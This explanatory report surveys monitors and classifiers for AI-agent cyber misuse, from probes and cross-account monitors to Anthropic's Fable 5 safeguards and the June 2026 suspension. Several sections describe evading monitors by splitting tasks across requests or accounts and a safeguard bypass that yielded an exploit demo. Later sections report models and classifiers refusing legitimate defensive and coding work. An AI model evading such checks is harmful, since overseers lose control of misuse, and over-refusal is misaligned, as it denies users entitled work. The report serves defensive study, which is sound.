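The table shows the error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted classifier. The disguised attacks were requests that another Gemini model had rewritten to hide their purpose.

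| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 20.7% |

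MultiMax found nearly all the long attacks but flagged about one in 13 harmless long prompts, as the invented example would suggest. The rolling probe was a better compromise, and the researchers chose it for further experiments. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources to train.

Legitimate security questions caused more false positives than ordinary traffic. The rolling probe flagged 6.7% of short security questions and 11.5% of harmless security conversations, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. This was partly because Kramár and colleagues chose to weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security question when they set the alarm thresholds. Most users therefore see few false alarms, but security professionals get a disproportionate share of them.

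### What the language model adds

The rolling probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The system uses the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to Gemini. Anthropic's cascade instead sends everything the probe flags to a second classifier.

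One such cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error rate was lowest when about 8% of prompts were sent to Flash. Sending more increased errors, presumably because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. The error bars overlap, so the cascade's accuracy advantage is less certain than its cost saving.

Google has since deployed cyber probes in Gemini, using lessons from this work. But the published error rates come from test prompts, and the researchers examined only the model's input, not the agent's replies or tool calls. Their long attacks also contained a recognisable harmful request. If an attacker splits the task, there may be no high-scoring window.

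### Monitors that remember the earlier requests

Splitting a task into smaller requests can get around a model's safety training as well as its classifiers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested this with 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model broke the questions into smaller ones and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 45–51% right, depending on the version of the method. The smaller questions were also harder for a classifier to recognise than ordinary jailbreaks. The researchers proposed judging a user's questions together, which requires the developer to know which questions came from the same user.

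*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much this kind of memory helps within one agent session. It used 582 harmful projects, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones. A language model played the agent and also made up the results of its tool calls. Other language models monitored the sessions, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones.

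A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful sessions, while one that read everything up to that point caught 96%. However, a false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for automatic blocking.

The researchers also measured whether the monitor's first alarm came at a useful moment. The monitor gets credit if that alarm comes at any point from the first harmful commitment to the tool call that completes the project. In one session, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68.

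By this standard, the monitor with the full history did worse than the one with no memory. Its first alarm was on time in only 17% of harmful sessions, compared with 33% for the monitor with no memory. When the researchers told the monitor to judge the agent's latest action rather than the overall intent of the conversation, the share rose to 43%. The best design, which extracted relevant quotations from the session and then judged those, was on time in half of the sessions. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same data.

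Most of the badly timed alarms were early. An early alarm still stops the attack, so it is less serious than a late one. But a reviewer who opened the trace at that point might find only preparation that an honest user could also have requested, which would be weak grounds for closing an account.

In some versions of the harmful sessions, the agent refused at its first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these versions. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives. That makes sense for a system that blocks actions, since there was no harmful action to block, but a developer investigating an account might still want to know what the user had requested.

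Reading the whole history is also expensive. If a session has *n* messages of *L* tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes *nL* tokens. One that rereads everything after each new message processes

*L* × (1 + 2 + ... + *n*) = *L* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

For a hypothetical session of 70 messages with 500 tokens each, that is about 1.24 million tokens instead of 35,000, or about 35 times as many. A developer can reduce this processing by saving the monitor's earlier computations or by checking less often, but checking less often gives the agent more time to act between checks.

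### Looking for one attack across many accounts

Even a monitor that keeps a complete record of one session can't detect the parts of an attack that happen in other accounts. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, divided its work between separate subagents and accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they built for this problem and tested on simulated attacks.

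The system first gives each request a suspicion score, as an ordinary monitor would. It then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses the embedding to group the request with related requests, which can come from any account. If the request is suspicious enough, or if its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

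The clusters make this fast enough to run while people are using the agents. If the system has grouped a million earlier requests into 2,000 clusters (invented numbers), it compares each new request with 2,000 clusters instead of a million requests. In the simulations, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor. The language model's review delayed the rest.

The attacks were security exercises split across several accounts. The researchers mixed them with ordinary coding and web tasks. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of the attacks while refusing 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%.

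With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor. When both were set to catch 85% of the attacks, the new monitor refused 4.3% of harmless conversations and the ordinary one refused 9%.

Memory across accounts clearly helped, but these error rates are still high. One of the simulations had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a false-positive rate of 1.5% means about 400 wrongly refused conversations. Misuse is probably much rarer in real traffic, and the researchers found that the new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

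The harmless traffic also contained little that resembled a penetration tester's work. Testers at different companies often use the same public frameworks, which send similar requests from unrelated accounts. A system that looks for related suspicious requests could mistake these testers for one attacker, so the false-positive rate for security professionals might be much higher than the published average.

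Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and clusters, which a real attacker normally couldn't. They found that it sometimes put parts of the same attack in different clusters and that old, ambiguous examples caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several related clusters, remove duplicate examples, and keep only the most suspicious ones. The monitor also got better at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused similar prompts when they switched accounts.

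The system groups requests by content rather than by account, so it could plausibly also help with stolen API keys, but the researchers didn't test this.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) provides another test of such systems. It spreads 109 messages containing parts of attacks across about 1,100 sessions. Around 1,000 of the sessions contain no attack, so any alarm they cause is false.

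### Hierarchical summaries

Another option is to shorten the sessions before comparing them. Anthropic summarises interactions and then reviews the summaries together, a method that its *Building safeguards for Claude* calls hierarchical summarisation. The company uses it to monitor computer use, where an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

This method suits computer use because individual actions reveal little about what the agent is doing. A click could submit a tax return or create a fake social media profile. A summary can record that the agent created a profile, and 40 such summaries from one account suggest an influence operation.

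It also saves a lot of reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an account has 200 sessions of 50,000 tokens each and that the first step reduces each session to 200 tokens. The second step then reads 40,000 tokens instead of 10 million. The first step still has to read every session once, but it doesn't have to reread the old ones when the user starts a new one.

However, the first step has to select the important details of each session without access to the others. "Tested a login on a database" is a reasonable summary of an administrator's work, but it leaves out which password the agent used. If another session shows that the agent took that password from a different company, the second step can't link the two sessions. A summary for cyber monitoring would therefore have to keep details such as targets and where credentials came from, even when they seem unimportant.

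### Models of attack stages

A monitor can also try to work out how far an attack has progressed, instead of summarising the session. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes this for agents that use tools through MCP. It divides an attack into six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection of malicious instructions, escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration (removing data). The monitor would sit between the agent and its tools and describe each call with 20 numbers, covering, for example, whether the call reads or writes data, how sensitive its contents are and whether it passes on data from an earlier call.

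A hidden Markov model would then estimate the current stage. It is "hidden" because the monitor sees the tool calls but not the stage itself. The model needs the probability of moving from each stage to each other stage, and the probability of seeing a particular kind of call in each stage. After every call, it updates its estimate:

new weight of a stage = fit of the call to that stage × chance of having reached it

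It then scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, there are only two stages, and the model gives trust building a 90% chance and escalation 10%. An attacker who is building trust has a 20% chance of moving to escalation with the next call, and one who has already escalated has a 90% chance of staying there. The chance of being in escalation at the next call is therefore

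0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

The call reads a file of passwords, as 40% of calls do during escalation and 5% do during trust building. The weights are 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.108 for escalation and 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.0365 for trust building, so the chance of escalation rises from 27% to about 75%.

ChainWatch would apply five rules to the estimated stages of the last ten calls. One would block an agent from sending data out over the network soon after reading sensitive material, and another would issue a warning if the session jumped ahead by two or more stages.

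The design has a serious weakness because it has no stage for ordinary work. The model would have to assign even a harmless session to one of the six attack stages, so only the rules could separate honest users from attackers. An agent that reads a confidential sales report and emails it to the finance director could trigger the blocking rule. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that another rule, which looks for sensitive data moving between several servers, could flag legitimate company workflows.

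Nobody has measured how often this would happen. ChainWatch is a design that has only been applied on paper, to five attacks from earlier research. For one of them, the paper reports a critical alert even though the only rule it names should produce a warning. The design is also mainly concerned with attacks in which somebody manipulates an agent against its user's wishes. If the user is the attacker, there may be no injection stage, and the developer would need different stages, perhaps based on the ATT&CK tactics.

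### Why the contents of tool calls matter

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) found that monitoring which tools an agent uses, without reading what it does with them, worked poorly for detecting attacks. Zavrak's detectors judged complete sessions using either metadata, such as tool names and the length of results, or the contents of the calls and results.

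He measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The main detector scored 0.64 with metadata, while detectors that read the contents scored from 0.89 to 0.975. The best were fairly simple statistical models that did not use the order of the calls.

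Zavrak tested attacks on agents, not misuse by their users. In his main dataset, an attacker had changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool sent back, or both. The agent often used the same tools as before, which helps explain why tool names revealed little. Someone who uses an agent to break into networks might leave clearer traces in the metadata, such as rapid login attempts on many systems. But a penetration tester could leave the same traces, and a detector would still need the session's contents to tell whose systems they were.

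The study also shows how easily a test can make a detector look better than it is. The main dataset has about 4,400 sessions but only 80 tasks, roughly 55 sessions each. If a researcher divides the sessions randomly between training and testing, the detector sees nearly every task during training. It can learn that sessions using the alarm clock tool are usually attacks in this dataset, which raises its test score without teaching it anything about attacks.

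A metadata detector scored 0.898 when Zavrak split the sessions at random, but 0.640 when he put each task entirely in either the training set or the test set. The score of a detector that used the sessions' contents fell from 0.992 to 0.891. The lower scores better indicate how the detectors would perform in real use, because customers constantly give agents tasks that the detector has never seen.

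Even with separate tasks, the scores may be too high. All the attacked sessions in the main dataset came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detector could have partly learned to recognise that model's style. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best score was 0.784.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, keeping entire families of attacks out of the training data. It compared two records of the same sessions. One contained the prompts, available tools and agent's messages. The other contained system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. Detectors generally worked best with both records.

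Their 4,047 sessions included some in which the user asked for something harmful under a harmless pretext, so this work is somewhat closer to misuse than Zavrak's. System calls can show that a program secretly opened a password file even if the agent's messages never mention it, but they don't show whether the user had permission. Typical harmless and malicious sessions also looked much alike on the most useful measurements, and the difference was in the extreme cases.

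### What each method needs to see and keep

The methods differ in how much of a customer's work they expose to the monitor. The table shows what each design requires. An operator might keep more than this for investigations or appeals.

| Method | What it reads | What it has to keep | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's input probes | The model's activations for the prompt | Nothing after the decision | Before the reply |
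| Monitor with session history | The prompts, replies and tool calls of one session | The session so far | During the session |
| Monitor across accounts | Content from many customers' sessions | Embeddings, scores and suspicious excerpts from earlier sessions | During the session |
| Hierarchical summaries | Every interaction once, then the summaries | Summaries linked to the account | After enough interactions have accumulated |
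| ChainWatch | Tool calls and results | The last ten calls, plus some information about the session and its tools | Before the next call |
| Zavrak's detector | Tool calls and results | The complete session | After the session |
| System-call detector | Operating system records and, ideally, the agent's messages | The complete session's records | After the session |

The developer of a hosted model can run the first four methods itself. System calls happen on the machine where the agent's tools run, which often belongs to the customer or a cloud company. A company can use records of them to protect its own agents, but an attacker has no reason to send those records to the model's developer.

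How long the developer keeps data also limits what it can detect. If it deleted everything after 30 days, for example, an attacker who collected passwords in January and used them in March would look like two unrelated users. Keeping only summaries or embeddings exposes less customer data than keeping whole sessions, but investigators may be unable to check whether an alarm was right, and customers who appeal a ban may have no record to support their case.

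Monitoring across accounts intrudes most on honest customers, because the system may store parts of their sessions and show them to a language model alongside parts of a stranger's. Some companies will refuse to let anyone inspect their agents' work like this. Zavrak notes that monitoring may then have to rely on metadata, which in his tests worked only slightly better than guessing.

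## How Claude Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity work

The developer of a monitor has to decide which actions it should stop, however much of a session it can read. Anthropic explained its choices in unusual detail in the summer of 2026, after releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was the first publicly available model in the Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable tier. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards.

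When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic designed the cyber classifiers to catch exploit writing and the other stages of an intrusion, such as reconnaissance and lateral movement.

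In Anthropic's own tests, these classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. An outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the partner tested only single requests, not harmful tasks split across several.

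### The four categories

In July, Anthropic published a list that divides cyber requests into four categories. The table gives some of its examples.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware; ransomware; tampering with logs; copying stolen data out of its owner's systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; lateral movement; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
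| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; researching an organisation from public sources; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging ordinary software; fixing known flaws; analysing logs; reverse engineering malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The categories mainly reflect how much an action helps attackers compared with defenders. Ransomware is very useful to criminals but of little use to anyone protecting a network, while installing security updates helps defenders and gives attackers almost nothing. Penetration testing is valuable to both. Anthropic says legitimate testing is distinguished by who does it and with what authorisation, which a classifier usually can't establish, so it blocks both legitimate and malicious testing.

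Anthropic also prohibits some actions that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, such as evading security tools. It does so because these actions could do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

The list also leaves out some crimes that involve computers, including most fraud, theft from cryptocurrency wallets and cheating in games. Separate classifiers cover some of these. The cyber rules prohibit a phishing email that delivers malware, but one that asks the victim for a bank transfer may fall under another classifier, even if an agent writes both in the same session.

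### Similar tool calls in different categories

The classifiers treat reverse engineering malware as benign and debugging it as prohibited. For either job, an agent might open the program in a decompiler, run it on an isolated machine, read the error messages and work out what each part does. The starting material can help distinguish them, because an analyst usually has only the compiled program from a victim's computer, while the malware's author is more likely to have the source code. The end product is a better clue, because the analyst wants a description or a detection rule and the author wants working malware.

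Neither clue is completely reliable. Suppose a piece of malware crashes on the analyst's test machine, and she asks an agent to repair a copy so she can observe what the malware does. The agent is then debugging malware, and until it writes its report, its trace could look very much like the malware author's.

Patching a known flaw counts as benign, while developing an exploit for it counts as high-risk. Both jobs can begin with an agent reading the public report, finding the faulty code and comparing it with a corrected version. Google's exploit_agent case began with such a comparison. A programmer may also have the agent write a short test that triggers the flaw, to check whether her patch works.

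After that, the tool calls should differ. The programmer's agent edits the faulty code and reruns the test to check the fix. The exploit developer's agent leaves the faulty code alone and keeps extending the test until it gives control of the program. The agent may then use the exploit against a machine outside the project. A classifier has a reasonable chance of telling the two apart if it sees the whole session, but it has very little evidence if it must decide when the agent writes the first test.

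Log analysis is easier to distinguish from log tampering. An agent reads the same files in both cases, but only tampering requires it to change or delete entries. Administrators also delete old logs to save space, so the classifier would also need to check whether the agent removed everything before a certain date or only the lines that recorded its own login.

Backups and data theft are much harder to tell apart, because an agent can use the same command to upload the same files to the same cloud service in both cases. The difference is whether the files belong to the user. The upload doesn't reveal whose they are, but an earlier tool call, such as one that steals a password, might.

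### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable, although Anthropic hasn't published a formula of its own. If *p* is the probability that a request is malicious, blocking it does less expected damage than answering it when

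*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

where *H* is the harm from answering a malicious request and *B* is the cost of blocking an honest one. Suppose that *H* is 99 times *B*. The two sides are equal when *p* is 1%, so the developer should block a request even if there is a 98% chance that it is honest.

A more capable model increases *H*, which lowers the threshold for blocking. Having another model answer blocked requests lowers the threshold too, because an honest user loses less. If an answer from Opus 4.8 halves *B*, the threshold in this example falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The fallback therefore makes it reasonable for Anthropic to block more honest users' requests by mistake.

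The fallback to Opus 4.8 helps some users more than others. Opus 4.8 had its own cyber classifiers, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* shows that they blocked prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests by default. A programmer whom Fable 5's classifiers flagged by mistake would usually get an answer from Opus 4.8, but both models' classifiers could block a penetration tester's request.

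The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unblock only one behaviour, so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may still get help only with requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution. The company says all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

The main public figure for how much the margin disrupts users is Anthropic's statement at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) and DCOD's *Claude Fable 5 d'Anthropic exaspère les experts de la cyber* (2026) both repeat the figure without measuring it independently. Anthropic based it on early data, and it covers biology, chemistry and distillation as well as cybersecurity. It also counts a session with twenty interruptions the same as a session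 with one.

Above all, the figure is an average over all users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of sessions involve security work and that the classifiers interrupt 90% of those, along with 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate is

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2.8%

This is comfortably below 5%, even though nine out of ten security sessions were interrupted. Anthropic's figure may well be accurate, but readers can learn very little from it about how useful Fable 5 was to a security team.

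### Flaws that other models can find

Searching for flaws is difficult to categorise because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Anthropic's rule depends on whether other widely available models can find the flaw. If they can, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix it too, since an attacker gains little by using Fable 5 instead. If they can't, Anthropic wants the classifiers to block the search. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits in either case.

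The line therefore moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before then would have been very valuable to an attacker, but finding it today is no help because every scanner already detects it. If open models trail closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI estimated, flaws that only Fable 5 could find at launch might move into the low-risk category by around the end of the year.

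A later test gives a rough idea of how narrow the restricted group might be. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its models 1,829 published vulnerabilities to rediscover. Mythos 5.2, released in November, found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, a difference of about 150. This is only an illustration, because ordinary users don't get Opus 5.5 without safeguards and other companies' models might find different vulnerabilities.

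The rule is hard to apply. When a user asks an agent to check code for bugs, the user doesn't know how difficult the bugs will be to find, and a classifier can't determine this from the request. A classifier could judge the model's reply instead, but it would still have to estimate whether another model could have found the same flaw. Anthropic doesn't explain how its classifiers do this.

The rule also makes Anthropic's limits depend on its least cautious competitor. If another company releases a powerful model with no safeguards, Fable 5 is allowed to find any flaw that model can find. This makes sense if only Anthropic follows the rule, because blocking Fable 5 would do little to stop attackers who could use the other model. But if every developer followed it, each release could loosen the limits on everyone else's models.

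The restrictions also hinder defenders, because they cover flaws that usually only top experts can find. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. It has since offered a partial solution, Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer fixes them. Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through this product without joining Anthropic's verification programme. They get the scan results, but not access to a general-purpose model that will also write exploits.

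### The suspension in June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

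The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it.

The two sides disagreed sharply about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company argued that if every developer had to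 recall models over such a narrow bypass, new releases would essentially stop. Ma's *'It's not a jailbreak'* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity chief executive also considered the research defensive.

They also disagreed about the warning. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier request didn't mention national security.

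Anthropic then checked whether other models could reproduce the technique's results. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This is good evidence against the claim that the bypass unlocked Fable 5's full abilities. Other researchers could repeat the test if they had Amazon's report, but Amazon told Fox Business that it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts or how much guidance the weaker models needed.

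Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work is less convincing. Under the categories it published in July, finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, but developing exploits is high-risk, even if a weaker model could write them. The demonstration may have been harmless, like a programmer's test for a patch, but it was close to something Anthropic says it blocks, and the company mentioned only the flaws in its first statement.

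The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Some US organisations had already received permission on 26 June to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though that figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles new techniques. Anthropic says that CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

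The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so programmers lost some legitimate help. Anthropic wanted to block what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, but its own rule would have allowed most of that work, which by the company's own account gave attackers nothing new.

To prevent a similar dispute, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, opened a programme through which researchers can report jailbreaks, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Ratings depend on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Reviewers can raise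 the calculated rating but can't lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples: a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks rates 4, while an attack example found in common tutorials rates 0. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities automatically rates 0, so on Anthropic's evidence Amazon's technique would probably rate at or near 0. The scale would make such disputes clearer, but the two sides would still have to agree on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities.

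### Complaints from security practitioners

Security professionals began complaining soon after the launch. One wrote in DCOD that Fable 5's safeguards rejected basic tasks such as writing a legitimate encryption function or examining test code. He added, citing TechCrunch, that the address of a technology blog post also triggered them. Anthropic's later list classifies discussing news and writing secure code as benign, so these blocks would be false positives by the company's own standards.

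DCOD attributes the errors to the system relying on rigid keywords instead of understanding context. A trained classifier that had learned to react to jargon would also explain them. DCOD also says the switch to Opus 4.8 happened silently, which contradicts Anthropic's statement that it informs users.

Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks was more positive. He told Help Net Security that a capability barely helps the industry when only 200 organisations have it, and that wider access would let defenders work as fast as attackers. This is a good argument for releasing Mythos-class models widely, but a weaker one for Fable 5 with these safeguards, because the classifiers blocked much of the work Boehm wanted defenders to do.

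Anthropic largely accepted the complaints. At launch, it said it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner. In its statement on the suspension, it cited users' complaints as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. Complaints are weak evidence of that, because a classifier that reacts to technical terms could block thousands of honest engineers and still miss an attacker who avoids those terms.

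Another complaint was about privacy. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep all traffic with Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. DCOD says this led Microsoft and other large companies to restrict their use of Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledges that the policy causes real problems with customers, but says it uses the data only for safety and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

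### The rules for Fable and Opus at the end of 2026

Anthropic has kept the division between Fable and Mythos in later versions. When Fable 5.1 became generally available in September, Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Its classifiers still block requests for penetration testing and exploit generation, and Opus 4.8 responds instead of Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need more than Fable offers for cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

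The classifiers seem to have become more precise. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, 40% fewer biology blocks and 55% fewer blocks overall. If these two fields accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks added no protection. Nobody outside the company has published a check of either the drop in blocks or the robustness of the new safeguards.

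Opus 5.5 has narrower restrictions. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that anyone can use the company's generally available models to review code, fix known flaws, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and sort through security alerts. The classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and attempts to confirm that an exploit works, unless the user has verified access. Including malware analysis is surprising, because Anthropic had listed reverse engineering malware as benign for Fable 5 three months earlier.

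Some activities remain off limits even for verified users. A later version of the same help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious aim. This list is much shorter than the prohibited category that Anthropic published for Fable 5 in July. It doesn't mention malware development or evading security tools, and approved penetration testers can now develop offensive tools. Anthropic seems to now allow some of the work it used to block for everyone, but only for people whose identity and work it has checked.

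## Verified access for security professionals at OpenAI and Anthropic

Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing because a request usually doesn't show whether the network's owner agreed to it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer verified access, in which they check a user's identity and work, then block fewer of that user's requests. This helps establish who is asking, but not whether the owner has permitted a particular test.

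### What makes a penetration test legitimate

Before a penetration test, the owner of the systems gives the testers written permission. The agreement defines which systems they may attack, called the scope, and sets rules such as when they may work and whom to call if something breaks. A tester can break the agreement without any criminal aim. Even then, OpenAI's cyber abuse policy prohibits dual-use work that lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond it.

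An agent could easily exceed the scope of an authorised test. Suppose a museum hires a tester to examine its online ticket shop, and her agent finds a password that also opens a server belonging to the museum's payment company. The museum can't give permission to attack another company's server, so logging in to it would be unauthorised, even if the tool call looked just like the previous one. A classifier could recognise the difference only if it had information about which servers the agreement covered.

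The trace rarely contains that agreement. The tester could paste it into her prompt, but the classifier couldn't check whether the museum had signed it or whether she was the person it named. GTG-1002's operators made considerable progress in 2025 just by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, and forging a letter from a client wouldn't have been much harder.

### Refusals at a student defence competition

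A model may be more likely to refuse honest users who say they have permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations, each a single legitimate request, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

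The models refused most often when students asked for help securing a system's configuration (43.8%) or analysing malware (34.3%). They never refused requests for log analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. However, those words and mentions of authorisation together predicted refusals only slightly better than guessing, while the overall meaning of the request predicted them well. The models were apparently reacting to how much a request generally resembled harmful ones.

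The refusal rate was 21.8% when students mentioned their authorisation, for example by saying that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% when they didn't. It reached 50% when a request also contained one of the attack words, but the published rates imply that this figure is based on only about ten conversations.

To test whether the mention caused refusals, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite refused requests without it, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the mention caused some refusals, but a model's answers vary, so some refused requests might have succeeded on a second try anyway. They don't report resending the original wording for comparison.

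Their method of counting refusals was also rough. Software searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file might well contain. This could have inflated the malware analysis figure in particular. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they found refusals in 35%, while the software found them in 50%. The researchers therefore call their published rates upper bounds.

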